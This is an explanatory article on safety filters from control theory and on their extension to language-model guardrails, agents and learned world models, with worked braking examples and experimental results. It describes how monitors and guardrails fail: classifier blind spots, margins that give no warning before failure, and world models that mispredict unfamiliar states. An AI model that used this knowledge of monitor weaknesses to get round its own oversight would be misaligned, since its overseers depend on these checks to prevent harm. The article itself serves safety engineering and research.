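# Safety filters for human-AI systems: how control theory decides whether an AI action is permitted or replaced

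## What a safety filter is and where it comes from

A safety filter checks each action a decision-maker proposes before the action takes effect, and either permits it or replaces it with a safe one. The decision-maker may be an autopilot, a robot's planning software, a language model or a human driver. An action passes the check if there would still be some way to avoid failure after it. Control engineers developed the method for aircraft, cars and robots, and since 2024 researchers have been extending it to AI systems that write text, operate software and talk with people.

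### A car and a queue of traffic

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards stationary traffic 75 m ahead. Its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s², and its driving software issues a new command every half second. Under full braking, the car needs v²/16 metres to stop from speed v, which is 56.25 m at 30 m/s.

If the software proposes to hold speed, the car will cover 15 m in the next half second and have 60 m left. Full braking would then still stop it with 3.75 m to spare, so the filter permits the command. If the software proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car will be doing 31 m/s with 59.75 m left, but it will need 60.06 m to stop, so the filter rejects the command and brakes at once.

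| Command for the next half second | Speed afterwards | Gap afterwards | Stopping distance | Spare distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 30 m/s | 60.00 m | 56.25 m | +3.75 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 31 m/s | 59.75 m | 60.06 m | −0.31 m |
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 26 m/s | 61.00 m | 42.25 m | +18.75 m |

The rejected command would not have caused a collision in that half second, so a simpler check that only looks for a collision before the next command would have passed it. That check would also let the car hold 30 m/s at 75, 60, 45 and 30 m from the queue, and would first reject the command at 15 m. Even if the car brakes from there, it hits the queue at nearly 26 m/s. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) use a car nearing a traffic jam to illustrate what they regard as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that breaks no constraint now can still lead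 to a state where failure is unavoidable.

### The parts of the filter

The driving software in this example is the task policy, the source of proposed actions. It pursues the task and need not take safety into account. A task policy can also be a person. In the assisted-motorsport system of *Safety with Agency* (2025), a human driver proposes the actions, and the filter changes them as little as it can.

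The filter has three parts. The fallback policy, which aims only to avoid failure, is full braking. The safety monitor subtracts the stopping distance from the remaining gap to give a score, here +3.75 or −0.31. The intervention scheme uses the score to choose a command, here by switching between the proposed command and the brakes. Another scheme would look for the acceptable command closest to the proposal, in this case an acceleration of just under 1.85 m/s². Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) argue in *The Safety Filter* that every safety filter relies on some fallback policy, whether or not its designers wrote one down.

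The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter, which here are those in which the gap has shrunk to zero. The safe set contains the states from which some course of action avoids failure for all future time. If the car can escape only by braking, its safe set is every combination of speed and gap in which the gap is at least v²/16. Many states belong to neither set. A car doing 31 m/s with 59.75 m left has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Much of the work in building a filter goes into finding the boundary between these states and the safe set.

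A filter that checks only one command ahead can keep the car safe indefinitely, by induction. The car starts in a state from which the fallback works, and the filter permits only commands after which the fallback would still work. The next decision therefore has at least one acceptable command, the fallback's own, and the same reasoning applies again. Hsu and colleagues call this a recursive safety guarantee. In the example, the car has 60 m left after holding speed once. Holding speed again would leave 45 m, too little to stop in, so the filter brakes and the car stops 3.75 m short. The filter doesn't need to predict what the driving software will propose.

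Much of the appeal of a safety filter is that engineers can design it without knowing the task, and design the task policy without thinking about safety. Hsu and colleagues show that the best policy that ignores safety, when run behind a perfect filter, performs as well as the best policy that handles safety itself. A learning algorithm can then explore freely on real hardware, since the filter stops actions that would break the hardware.

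These calculations hold only if the brakes deliver 8 m/s² and the measurements are recent. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver 5 m/s², the car needs 90 m to stop, so at 75 m it was already outside the safe set before the filter made its first decision. At 30 m/s the spare 3.75 m lasts an eighth of a second, and a longer delay between sensing and braking uses it up. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines, lists among a filter's requirements fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, feasible corrective actions and a fallback for when the computation fails. A safety guarantee states the conditions under which a named class of failure will not happen, which is how Hsu and colleagues answer critics who sometimes object that such guarantees promise an impossible "absolute safety". Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, and the guarantee does not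 apply outside them.

A filter can also be too cautious. A robot can avoid every collision by never moving, and Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway. This fault is called conservatism, the degree to which a filter rejects actions that would have been safe. The least-restrictive filter leaves every action alone until the last moment at which the fallback still works. Nobody can compute this filter exactly for most robots of practical interest, and the families of filters differ largely in what they use instead.

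### From pursuit games to a common framework

The mathematics of safety filters began with problems of pursuit. Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, in 1948 and sketched the basic ideas in a November 1951 internal paper, "Games of pursuit". According to *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, he published the theory only in RAND papers and memoranda until 1965. One of these, Isaacs (1954), *Differential Games II*, examines what a differential game is. In such a game, two players with opposed aims steer the same continuously changing system, as a pursuer and an evader do.

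Isaacs separated games of kind, which have a winner, from games of degree, which have a score. In a pursuit, the game of kind is about whether the pursuer catches the evader, and the game of degree is about how close the pursuer ever comes. Solving the game of degree also solves the game of kind, because the pursuer wins if the closest distance under best play is below the capture radius. The best moves in the game of degree are also best in the game of kind. In a safety problem, failure replaces capture and a controller replaces the evader. The closest distance becomes the safety value function, which is the smallest margin that will ever occur from a given state if the controller acts optimally. The pursuer represents whatever the controller cannot command, such as wind, errors in the model or other people.

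Half a century later, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, turned this into a usable algorithm. Their method works backwards from failure to compute every state from which an adversary can force it within a set time, a region now often called the backward reachable tube. Simulation checks only one trajectory at a time, and there are too many to run them all. As an example, they suggest two aircraft, where failure means coming within five miles of each other horizontally. The region to avoid then stretches many miles ahead of an aircraft and hardly at all behind it, because aircraft fly forwards. When the formulation had to favour one side, Mitchell and colleagues favoured the adversary, because overestimating the dangerous region is safer than underestimating it.

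The approach is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, after the type of equation it solves. It divides the space of states into a grid, so memory and computing time grow exponentially with the number of variables. In 2005, problems with up to three variables ran interactively and those with four or five ran slowly. In 2023, Hsu and colleagues still put the practical limit at six. The internal state of a language model has thousands of variables, so nobody can apply the aircraft method directly to a chatbot.

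Researchers in a second line of work look for a function that can be used to prove a set safe, even if that set is smaller than the largest safe one. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this approach to the 1940s, when the mathematician Nagumo showed that a system stays inside a region if its motion does not point outwards at any point on the region's edge. The spare distance in the braking example illustrates the idea. It stays constant under full braking, so a car with 18.75 m to spare stops 18.75 m short. Even at the edge of the safe set, where the spare distance is zero, full braking keeps the car from crossing over.

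Early versions for controlled systems required that the function never decrease anywhere in the region. For the car, this would mean full braking no matter how far ahead the road was clear. The modern control barrier function can decrease while its value is high, but the maximum rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the edge of the region. Ames and colleagues pair it with an optimisation that changes the proposed command as little as possible. Once such a function has been found, running the filter takes little computation. Finding one for a complicated system is hard, and Hsu and colleagues describe it as an open research problem.

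Predictive filters avoid both computations. At every decision they simulate the proposed command followed by the fallback, and check that the system ends in a small region known to be safe, such as standing still. The braking example works this way. The method is easy to build, but it considers only the escape that the designers prepared. In the braking example, a filter with no other fallback would have intervened even if the car could have swerved into an empty lane. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares the states in which three filters with prepared fallbacks leave the task policy alone.

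These communities developed separate vocabularies and sometimes reinvented one another's results. Hsu and colleagues wrote their review, now a standard reference, to bring this work into one framework made up of a fallback policy, monitoring and intervention. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three parts and treats the safety value function and the barrier function as two ways of supplying them.

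### Language models and the guardrails around them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Inside the network, the text so far is represented by long vectors of numbers, called hidden states or, more generally, latent states. Such a vector describes the model's current state, as speed and gap do for the car. Developers shape a trained model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples or on people's ratings of its answers.

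An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its output as actions, such as clicks on a web page, purchases, or commands to a vehicle. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's action as a sequence of tokens that something else converts into a physical event. For example, the words "steer left" become a rate of turn.

Fine-tuning happens before a model is released. After release, the usual protection is a run-time check called a guardrail. An input guardrail examines the user's request before the model processes it, and an output guardrail examines the answer before anyone sees it or any software executes it. Most combine a classifier that labels text as acceptable or not with a rule that blocks whatever fails. In control theory terms, such a guardrail has a monitor but no designed fallback policy.

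Pandya and colleagues criticise both the classifier and the refusal. The classifier is trained on labelled text, or at best on the outcome of a single step, but the harm depends on later consequences. For example, an order to buy something reads the same whether the customer's account holds ten thousand dollars or ten. They also object that a refusal may not prevent harm. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle and a guardrail blocks its output, the car keeps moving, and in the braking example it would reach the queue in 2.5 seconds.

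One can think of refusal as a fallback policy that always does nothing. This works when doing nothing keeps the world out of the failure set, as when someone asks a chatbot for instructions to build a bomb, but not once the system is responsible for something already in motion. Pandya and colleagues therefore train a guardrail, ReGuard, that supplies a replacement action along with the verdict.

A more cautious approach is to keep language models out of fast decisions. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs in which the model acts as a slow supervisor, adjusting goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller with proven properties runs the machine at millisecond rates. Every model output first passes through a safety filter, which still deals with physical quantities. Du and Chan report that even these designs mostly lack formal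 proofs of stability. The designs also require an inner controller with known dynamics, which a conversation does not have.

### The proposal to filter human-AI interaction

Bajcsy and Fisac argued in 2024 for extending the filter itself. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. The chatbot recommends taking a bowl, and the child puts a metal one in the microwave. The text of the advice is harmless, so it gives a classifier no grounds to block it. The danger comes a step later and depends on what the child does, much as the danger in accelerating came after the half second in which the car accelerated. A filter that predicted the consequences would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

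Bajcsy and Fisac keep the three parts and change what they operate on. The model's latent state replaces positions and speeds, and an action can be a sentence or an online transaction. In the game, an imagined user replaces the pursuer and makes the worst choices that the designers consider possible. Their main argument for borrowing from control theory is that a system in a continuing interaction must be able to escape a hazard as well as detect it, and that control engineers have always computed the two together.

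By their account, filters had until then existed only for physical systems with a handful of well-understood variables. They offered a theorem and a design, but no working system. They also concede that components learned from data will probably allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. Such assurances are weaker than the engineer's guarantee that failure is impossible while the assumptions hold, and don't rule out very rare events with very large consequences.

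The proposal rests on distinguishing values from needs. Values are what people would like an AI system to do well, and mathematically they form the objective, the quantity to maximise. Needs are conditions whose violation would do a person unacceptable and often irreparable damage, such as bodily injury or financial ruin. These are the constraints, and Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as meeting them at all times. The driver in the first example values arriving early but needs to avoid hitting the queue.

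The difference matters because an objective lets gains for some people outweigh harm to others. A chatbot that maximises average user satisfaction can score higher by giving investment advice that pleases thousands of people and ruins one. A constraint rules that advice out, however much the others gain. Fine-tuning on human ratings mostly concerns values, which a filter leaves to the task policy, so an answer can pass every safety check and still be useless. The drawback of this strictness is that each additional need can only shrink the safe set, and a vague or very long list of needs would leave the filter with little it could permit.

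## Stating what counts as failure

To build a filter around a need such as "do not ruin this person financially", the designer must first turn the need into a test that a computer can run. The designer chooses the failure set, then a margin function that gives each state a number. The number is positive outside the failure set, negative inside it, and larger the further the state is from failure. The safety value function depends on these margins, so any mistake in them carries over into the rest of the filter.

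In the braking example, the margin is the gap to the queue and the safety value is the spare distance. Accelerating leaves a margin of 59.75 m but a negative safety value, because the margin measures only the current gap, while the value function also accounts for what happens next.

### Three margins compared

| Margin | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | Clearance in metres | Speed, what the obstacle is, injuries without a collision |
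| Budget minus cart total | Money left in dollars | What is in the cart, charges outside the total, whether the customer needs the goods |
| 0.5 minus a classifier's probability that a text is offensive | How confident the classifier is | Harms absent from the labels, who reads the text, what the reader does next |

Distance is the easiest of these to work with, because a sensor can measure it and it shrinks steadily as the car approaches an obstacle. A margin based only on distance leaves out speed, which the value function later accounts for. It also leaves out other things, such as whether the obstacle is a cardboard box or a child, and nothing later in the design accounts for those.

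The budget margin is exact, but it gives an empty cart the best possible score. The margin must also be checked at a specified time. In the shopping test of Pandya and colleagues, a run succeeds if the cart's final total is under $50. From one starting cart, the agent can meet the budget only by using all five of its allowed removals on the largest items. That cart's total is already above $50, so the run would count as a failure from the start if the limit applied at every moment.

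The classifier's margin measures confidence, not severity. A clearly but mildly rude text can score −0.4, while a text with a 30% chance of being a death threat scores +0.2. The 0.5 cut-off is a convention, and moving it changes the failure set.

A system with several requirements can measure its safety by the smallest of their margins, which is negative whenever any one of them is. This compares margins in different units, so 3 m of clearance and $3 of budget count as equally close to failure. Rescaling a margin doesn't change which states count as failures, but it can change which requirement looks most urgent.

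### Where the specification comes from

Bajcsy and Fisac sort the sources of a specification by whether a need is shared by everyone or specific to one person, and by whether anyone states it explicitly.

Factory rules are common, explicit rules that representatives of society agree on and designers write into the system. Bajcsy and Fisac regard Constitutional AI as an early version, in which developers train a model to recognise harmful, unethical or illegal responses using examples the designers generated.

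Common sense covers needs that everyone has but nobody bothers to state, such as not being electrocuted. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest asking a language model to identify these needs. They gave GPT-4 a conversation in which an assistant tells a child, home alone, to put popcorn kernels in a bowl, cover it with a plate and microwave it for four minutes. When asked whether the user might have been harmed, GPT-4 answered that the bowl might not be microwave-safe and that trapped steam could blow the cover off. They call this anecdotal evidence, and the question asked only whether harm was possible. A model that looks for any possible harm will find some in most cooking advice, so a failure set built from such answers would be very large.

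The system learns a person's individual, explicit needs from direct feedback. Someone with a severe allergy has to tell the system about it, for instance by correcting its answers or labelling some as harmful.

Need reading means inferring a person's unstated needs from their behaviour. A future chatbot might notice that a topic distresses someone, perhaps because of a trauma they have never mentioned. This is the most speculative source. If the inference is wrong, the system withholds something from a person who never asked for protection and may not know the protection exists.

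### The failure set that a filter can enforce

Bajcsy and Fisac define the true failure set over the state of the world and the person's inner state. It contains every combination of the two in which a critical need goes unmet because the person is injured, financially ruined, ostracised or psychologically harmed. No sensor measures a person's inner state, so they define another set over the AI system's own latent state. This inferred failure set contains every latent state in which the system cannot rule out that a failure has occurred. Their theorem about human-AI filters guarantees only that the system stays out of the inferred set.

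For a car the two sets are nearly the same, because a driver-assistance system can detect a collision. Bajcsy and Fisac contrast this with a chatbot that produces a racist microaggression and cannot readily detect its effect on the user. The filter's guarantee could then hold even though the user is hurt.

The word "may" narrows this gap. A latent state stands for a range of possible situations, and it belongs to the inferred set if even one of them is bad. This protects the person if the true situation lies within that range. But a system that knows little about someone's feelings can rarely rule out distress, so on a strict reading most conversations would count as failures. The definition doesn't specify how likely a harm must be before it counts, so designers have to decide.

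The inferred set is also limited to distinctions in the latent state, the learned representation of the situation that a latent safety filter works on. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that such a filter fails when this representation lacks the safety-relevant information.

### Outcomes or text

For a language model, a designer can define failure as an outcome, such as an overdrawn account, or as a property of text, such as offensiveness. Outcomes are closer to what the designer wants to prevent, because the wording of an order does not show whether the account can cover it. But training on outcomes requires a source of them, such as a simulated shop, a driving simulator or a sensor, and nobody has a simulator that shows whether a conversation about investments leaves the user bankrupt two years later.

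For text, designers need only labels, which are far easier to produce than a simulator. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses a learned safety classifier to define the safe set of a language model's hidden states, and designers can combine several such constraints. Labels work best for insults and threats, which do their harm when someone reads them. For medical or financial advice, a label is an annotator's guess about what a reader would do with it, and the same sentence may help one reader and seriously harm another.

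### Changing the specification after training

Most filters fix the failure set before training, because the value function depends on it. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user choose the failure set after training by supplying a picture of what to avoid. In the paper's example, a robot arm that sweeps clutter off a table may have to keep objects out of one area now and collect them there later.

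A world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change, turns the user's picture and the current camera view into vectors. A small network called the projector then transforms these vectors so that their similarity reflects closeness to failure. The margin is the negative of the cosine similarity between the transformed vectors, so it is −1 when they point in the same direction and +1 when they point in opposite directions. The failure set consists of all states whose margin is at or below a threshold.

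The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting cut-offs from examples. The researchers take pairs of images that count as showing the same failure and compute the margin for each pair. With 99 pairs and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the 90th smallest margin becomes the threshold. A new pair of the same kind will fall inside the failure set at least 90% of the time. Training uses random images from the data in place of the user's picture, so the value function and the fallback policy learn to accept any such picture as input.

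The researchers first tested this on a simulated car that moves at a constant 1 m/s and can only steer, for which they could compute the true safe set on a grid. Failure meant coming within half a metre of the position shown in the picture.

| Filter | Balanced accuracy of the monitor | Runs in which the fallback avoided failure |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed region, ordinary failure classifier | 96.5% | 90.8% |
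| One fixed region, similarity margin | 94.6% | 90.4% |
| Any region, similarity margin (AnySafe) | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| Any region, without the projector | 75.5% | 83.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the monitor's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe ones. Most of the small drop in balanced accuracy came from replacing the classifier with a similarity measure, and letting the picture vary caused almost no further drop. The projector was essential because raw similarity between the world model's vectors is a poor indicator of danger.

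Thresholds calibrated for larger distances also kept the car farther away. With thresholds set for 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, its closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m. The fallback still failed in 8 to 12% of runs from states that were truly safe. The statistical guarantee covers recognising a failure when it appears, but not the learned value function and fallback that these runs depended on.

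Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 recorded sweeps on a real robot arm, each pushing objects towards a forbidden area. Their filter kept the objects further from the area than the threshold distance and succeeded more often than a set of three filters, each trained for one fixed region. None of those three detected the danger when the picture showed a forbidden area between two of their regions.

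The user can't define failure with just any picture. The method assumes that the world model has seen such images in training, and the projector needs many labels. In the tabletop task, those labels came from the objects' positions, so from a picture of a broken glass the filter would detect where the glass was but not that it was broken.

People can specify in words which feature matters. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains one filter that accepts a constraint written as a sentence. The filter performs competitively with filters built for single constraints and generalises partly to instances it has not seen. However, it does not guarantee that the system will obey the sentence, and it performs worse on unfamiliar constraints. It handles only the types of constraint it was trained on, such as avoiding an obstacle or approaching an object.

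### Barrier functions written by language models

A language model can also translate a stated requirement into mathematics. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write barrier functions for a simulated car that must stay within a set distance of the lane's centre. The prompt gave examples and required each function to be at least zero at the centre and at most zero at the left and right limits.

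The car followed the same path under four different functions. The controller needs only the function's sign to estimate the probability that the car will stay in the allowed region for some time ahead. An ordinary control barrier method is more sensitive to the choice of function, because the function's shape determines how fast the car may approach the region's edge.

The sign still has to be right everywhere, and checks at three points cannot establish that. Of the four generated functions printed in the paper, three give a car halfway to the limit a score of 0.88, 0.60 or 0.41. The fourth, exp(−|e|/e_max) − 1, where e is the distance from the centre and e_max the limit, gives −0.39. The formula may be a misprint, but it is zero at the centre and negative everywhere else, so it passes all three checks while treating the entire lane except its centre line as failure. One of the prompt's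 own examples, cos(πe/2e_max), turns positive again beyond three times the limit, so a car far off the road would count as safe.

A solver can replace such spot checks with a proof. In *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes a barrier certificate, a function that is negative at the starting states and positive at the unsafe ones, and that no trajectory can take from negative to positive. In one two-variable problem, the system starts with x₁ between 0.1 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.55, and the unsafe region begins at x₁ = 0.45 and x₂ = 0.6. The generated function, x₁² + x₂² − 0.5, is about −0.04 at the starting corner nearest the unsafe region and +0.06 at the nearest unsafe corner. The state shrinks a hundredfold at every step, so the function stays below zero.

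Each proposal is first tested at 5,000 sample points. A solver then tries to prove that the conditions hold for all states, and any counterexample goes back to the language model for another attempt. With Claude Sonnet 4, this loop solved 90 of 100 problems, compared with 41 for a single prompt. With ChatGPT-4o, it solved 46, compared with 17 for a single prompt. Most of the unsolved problems were too complicated for the model, the solver or both.

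These proofs establish whether the system stays out of the unsafe region, which people defined beforehand as balls and rectangles. No solver can check whether those shapes capture the harm.

### How a bad specification shows itself

If the labels don't cover a harm, the filter's records won't show it. For example, a shopping agent that stays within its budget by removing the customer's medicine has a positive margin throughout. The designers will learn of the problem only from evidence they didn't use to build the margin, such as complaints or injuries.

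A margin can also stay flat until the failure happens. Suppose a classifier gives four successive versions of a growing sentence probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.97 of being offensive. The margin stays near +0.48 and then drops to −0.47, so a monitor that uses it directly gives no warning. A value function can predict later failures, but it has to be trained on data that contain failures, and a flat margin doesn't show which changes lead towards failure. Agrawal and colleagues make this criticism of ordinary failure classifiers, although in their car test the classifier did slightly better than the graded margin. Failures were easy to find in that small arena, and the lack of warning probably matters more where they are rare.

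When people's needs differ, the designer must choose between one rule for everyone and a rule for each person. A general rule against recommending peanuts protects people who are allergic but restricts everyone else, while a personal rule works only if the system has information about who is allergic. If users can set the rules, they can also remove protection, as when the owner of the sweeping robot opens a forbidden area. A designer can prevent this by using the smaller of a fixed margin and the user's own, so that users can add failures but not remove the ones set at the factory.

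In Wang and colleagues' main tests, by contrast, the language model read a driver's instructions and set the permitted distance from the lane's centre to 3, 5 or 10 m, with larger values for more aggressive driving. Some instructions asked for a smaller safety margin in return for speed. On a simulated icy road with Gemini 2.5 Flash, switching from aggressive to cautious instructions cut the car's average speed by 18% and its average distance from the centre from 0.90 m to 0.39 m. The researchers measured safety as the share of time the car stayed within 3 m of the centre, whatever limit the model had set, and that share was at least 96%.

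The system adapted as intended, but a taste for fast driving is a value in Bajcsy and Fisac's sense, and here it changed what counted as failure. Ten metres from the centre of a lane is off most roads. When drivers wrongly said that the icy road was dry, measurements of the tyres' grip corrected the error during the drive, but no measurement could have corrected a limit that was too wide.

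## Choosing the state and the model that predicts what follows

A margin and a value function both take a state as input, so after defining failure, a designer must decide what the state contains. In the braking example, it contains speed and gap. At 60 m from the queue, a car doing 30 m/s can still stop, while a car doing 31 m/s cannot. A filter that receives only the gap has to treat the two cars alike, so it either lets the faster car crash or brakes the slower one unnecessarily.

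A state is good enough for a safety filter if any two situations that share it are equally safe, now and after any sequence of actions. Speed and gap meet this condition only while the road's grip stays the same. If the road may be wet or dry, the state has to include grip as well.

The filter also needs a model that predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action. For the car, the model calculates that holding 30 m/s for half a second shortens the gap by 15 m. If the model underestimated that distance, the filter would permit commands that it should reject.

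### Written states and learned states

Engineers who define a state by hand name each variable, choose a sensor for it and derive the equations of motion. Every number has a meaning people can check. But if a robot arm has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any, safety depends on the shape of the soft bag and where each sweet lies inside it. No sensor measures these things, and nobody has usable equations for them.

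The alternative is a latent state, a vector that a neural network computes from camera images. A world model then predicts how this vector will change. For text, a language model's hidden states can serve as the state. Because nobody chooses what the numbers in a latent state represent, it is hard to tell whether something is missing. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes this as a change from known to unknown unknowns. With a hand-written state, an engineer who can't measure a variable can still estimate it and track the uncertainty, but a learned state may lack the variable altogether.

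### Building a latent safety filter

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter of this kind for a robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles.

1. The researchers recorded 1,300 attempts at handling the bag. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, lifted the bag without a spill in 150 and spilled sweets in the other 150. They then labelled by hand the images that showed a spill.
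2. They trained a world model on the recordings. An existing image network served as the encoder and turned camera images into latent states of 256 × 384 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next latent state from the last three and the arm's actions. The world model stayed fixed from then on.
3. They trained a small classifier on the labelled latent states, with a positive output for safe images and a negative one for spills. This classifier is the margin function, and the latent states with negative outputs form the failure set.
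4. They ran the reachability computation inside the world model. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, tried out actions on predicted latent states, and the classifier scored the results. From these imagined futures it learned a value function and a fallback policy, using an equation that ties each state's value to that of the best state reachable from it. This stage spilled no real sweets and needed no demonstrations of how to recover.
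5. At run time, 15 times a second, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If its value is above 0.3, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over. A threshold of zero would do in theory, and the extra margin allows for errors and delays.

The classifier and the value function serve different purposes, as they do for the car. In a simulated task with blocks, the researchers ran both on a 28-step recording of the arm knocking two blocks over. The classifier detected failure only at the end, when the blocks had fallen, while the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

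### What the filter prevented

Nakamura and colleagues first tested how much accuracy a filter loses by using a latent state. They simulated a car that has to steer around an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. The latent filter, which received images and the car's heading, classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a filter trained with the car's true position and heading. The latent filter's fallback kept the car safe for 240 of 250 truly safe starting states, compared with 246 for the other filter. The differences were small, but the training data covered this small arena thoroughly.

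In the block task, a simulated arm had to pick up a green block standing between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. Its task policy had already been trained with a penalty for toppling. The researchers compared their filter with one that estimates the risk of failure and intervenes when the estimate exceeds a chosen level. They ran each filter from 50 starting positions.

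| Filter | Block lifted safely | Red block toppled | Task unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk estimate, limit 0.10 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk estimate, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Despite the penalty, the task policy toppled blocks in over a third of runs. Tightening the risk limit mostly kept the arm from finishing the task. The latent filter reduced failures without that drawback, though one run in five still failed.

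For the test with the real bag, the researchers deliberately trained a poor task policy. Its demonstrations showed a person lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside so that nothing fell out. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag's contents. The filter cut this to 4 of 15, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it. Fifteen runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but the poor policy's spills also became much smaller with the filter.

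The filter still worked with Skittles bags in new colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer and hold sweets of different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised these as bags of sweets, but that the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

### When the world model has no data

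A gap in the data can make a filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the car's training data, the filter treated failure as unavoidable in states where only a right turn could prevent it. Leaving out failures is more dangerous. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

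*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of a car with two forbidden regions, one of which the car never entered in the training data. The world model predicted that if the car drove into that region, it would jump back out to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions treats the region as harmless.

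UNISafe treats high uncertainty as a failure in itself. It trains five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state, each from a different random start. Their predictions are similar where training data are plentiful and tend to differ where data are lacking. Each network also predicts how much the outcome varies by chance. The uncertainty score u excludes this variation, so an unpredictable but familiar event does not raise it.

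The new margin is the smaller of the classifier's margin and κ(ε − u), where u is the uncertainty, ε is its highest acceptable value, and κ is a positive scaling factor. The reachability computation then runs as before and yields a fallback policy that avoids both known failures and actions whose results the model cannot predict.

The researchers set the threshold ε by conformal prediction on held-out recordings, so that most of the familiar transitions fall below it. This bounds the rate of false alarms, but not how often an unfamiliar transition goes unnoticed, because the researchers had no unfamiliar transitions to calibrate on.

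In one test, the car's training data consisted of 1,000 safe drives, so the filter had to infer the whole failure region from uncertainty. It recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When ε was raised by 0.3, it recognised only 43% of the unsafe states. A variant that only checked whether the predicted latent state looked familiar recognised 56% of the unsafe states, since world models often produce familiar-looking predictions from unfamiliar inputs.

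A harder simulated task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The researchers ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter, known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
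| UNISafe, chance variation included in the score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with the earlier latent filter, but it intervened about five times as often. Most of the failures it avoided became unfinished runs. The last row shows why the score should leave out chance variation: including it avoided only slightly more failures and left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. The researchers also replayed 50 recordings of Jenga tower collapses on a real robot arm, and fewer towers fell with UNISafe than with the earlier filter.

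Disagreement between networks is a poor signal of error when all of them are wrong in the same way. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone in which a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks had all learned the old speed, so they agreed, the uncertainty score stayed low, and the car hit the obstacle.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the model's error directly. At each step, their filter compares the latent state it predicted with the one it infers from the new camera image. Recent errors set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter acts on the lowest safety value it can find inside that ball. When predictions are accurate, the ball is small and the filter interferes little. In the slippery zone, the error rose immediately and the filter steered away in time.

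They also tested the method on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, in 480 runs across four filters. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other filters. The search inside the ball raised computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which is still fast enough for a controller running 15 times a second.

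This filter can react only after an error appears, and Cao and Bansal claim no formal safety guarantee for it. In a simulated task where they changed the model's timing or delayed its images, UNISafe had fewer failures but often stalled the arm.

### When the latent state leaves something out

More data will not help if the latent state cannot represent the relevant quantity. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter with an ordinary colour camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, whereas a filter that also had an infrared camera lifted it in all 20.

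The second task was to avoid spilling rice from an opaque bottle. A colour camera shows a spill once it happens, but it can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made that mistake once.

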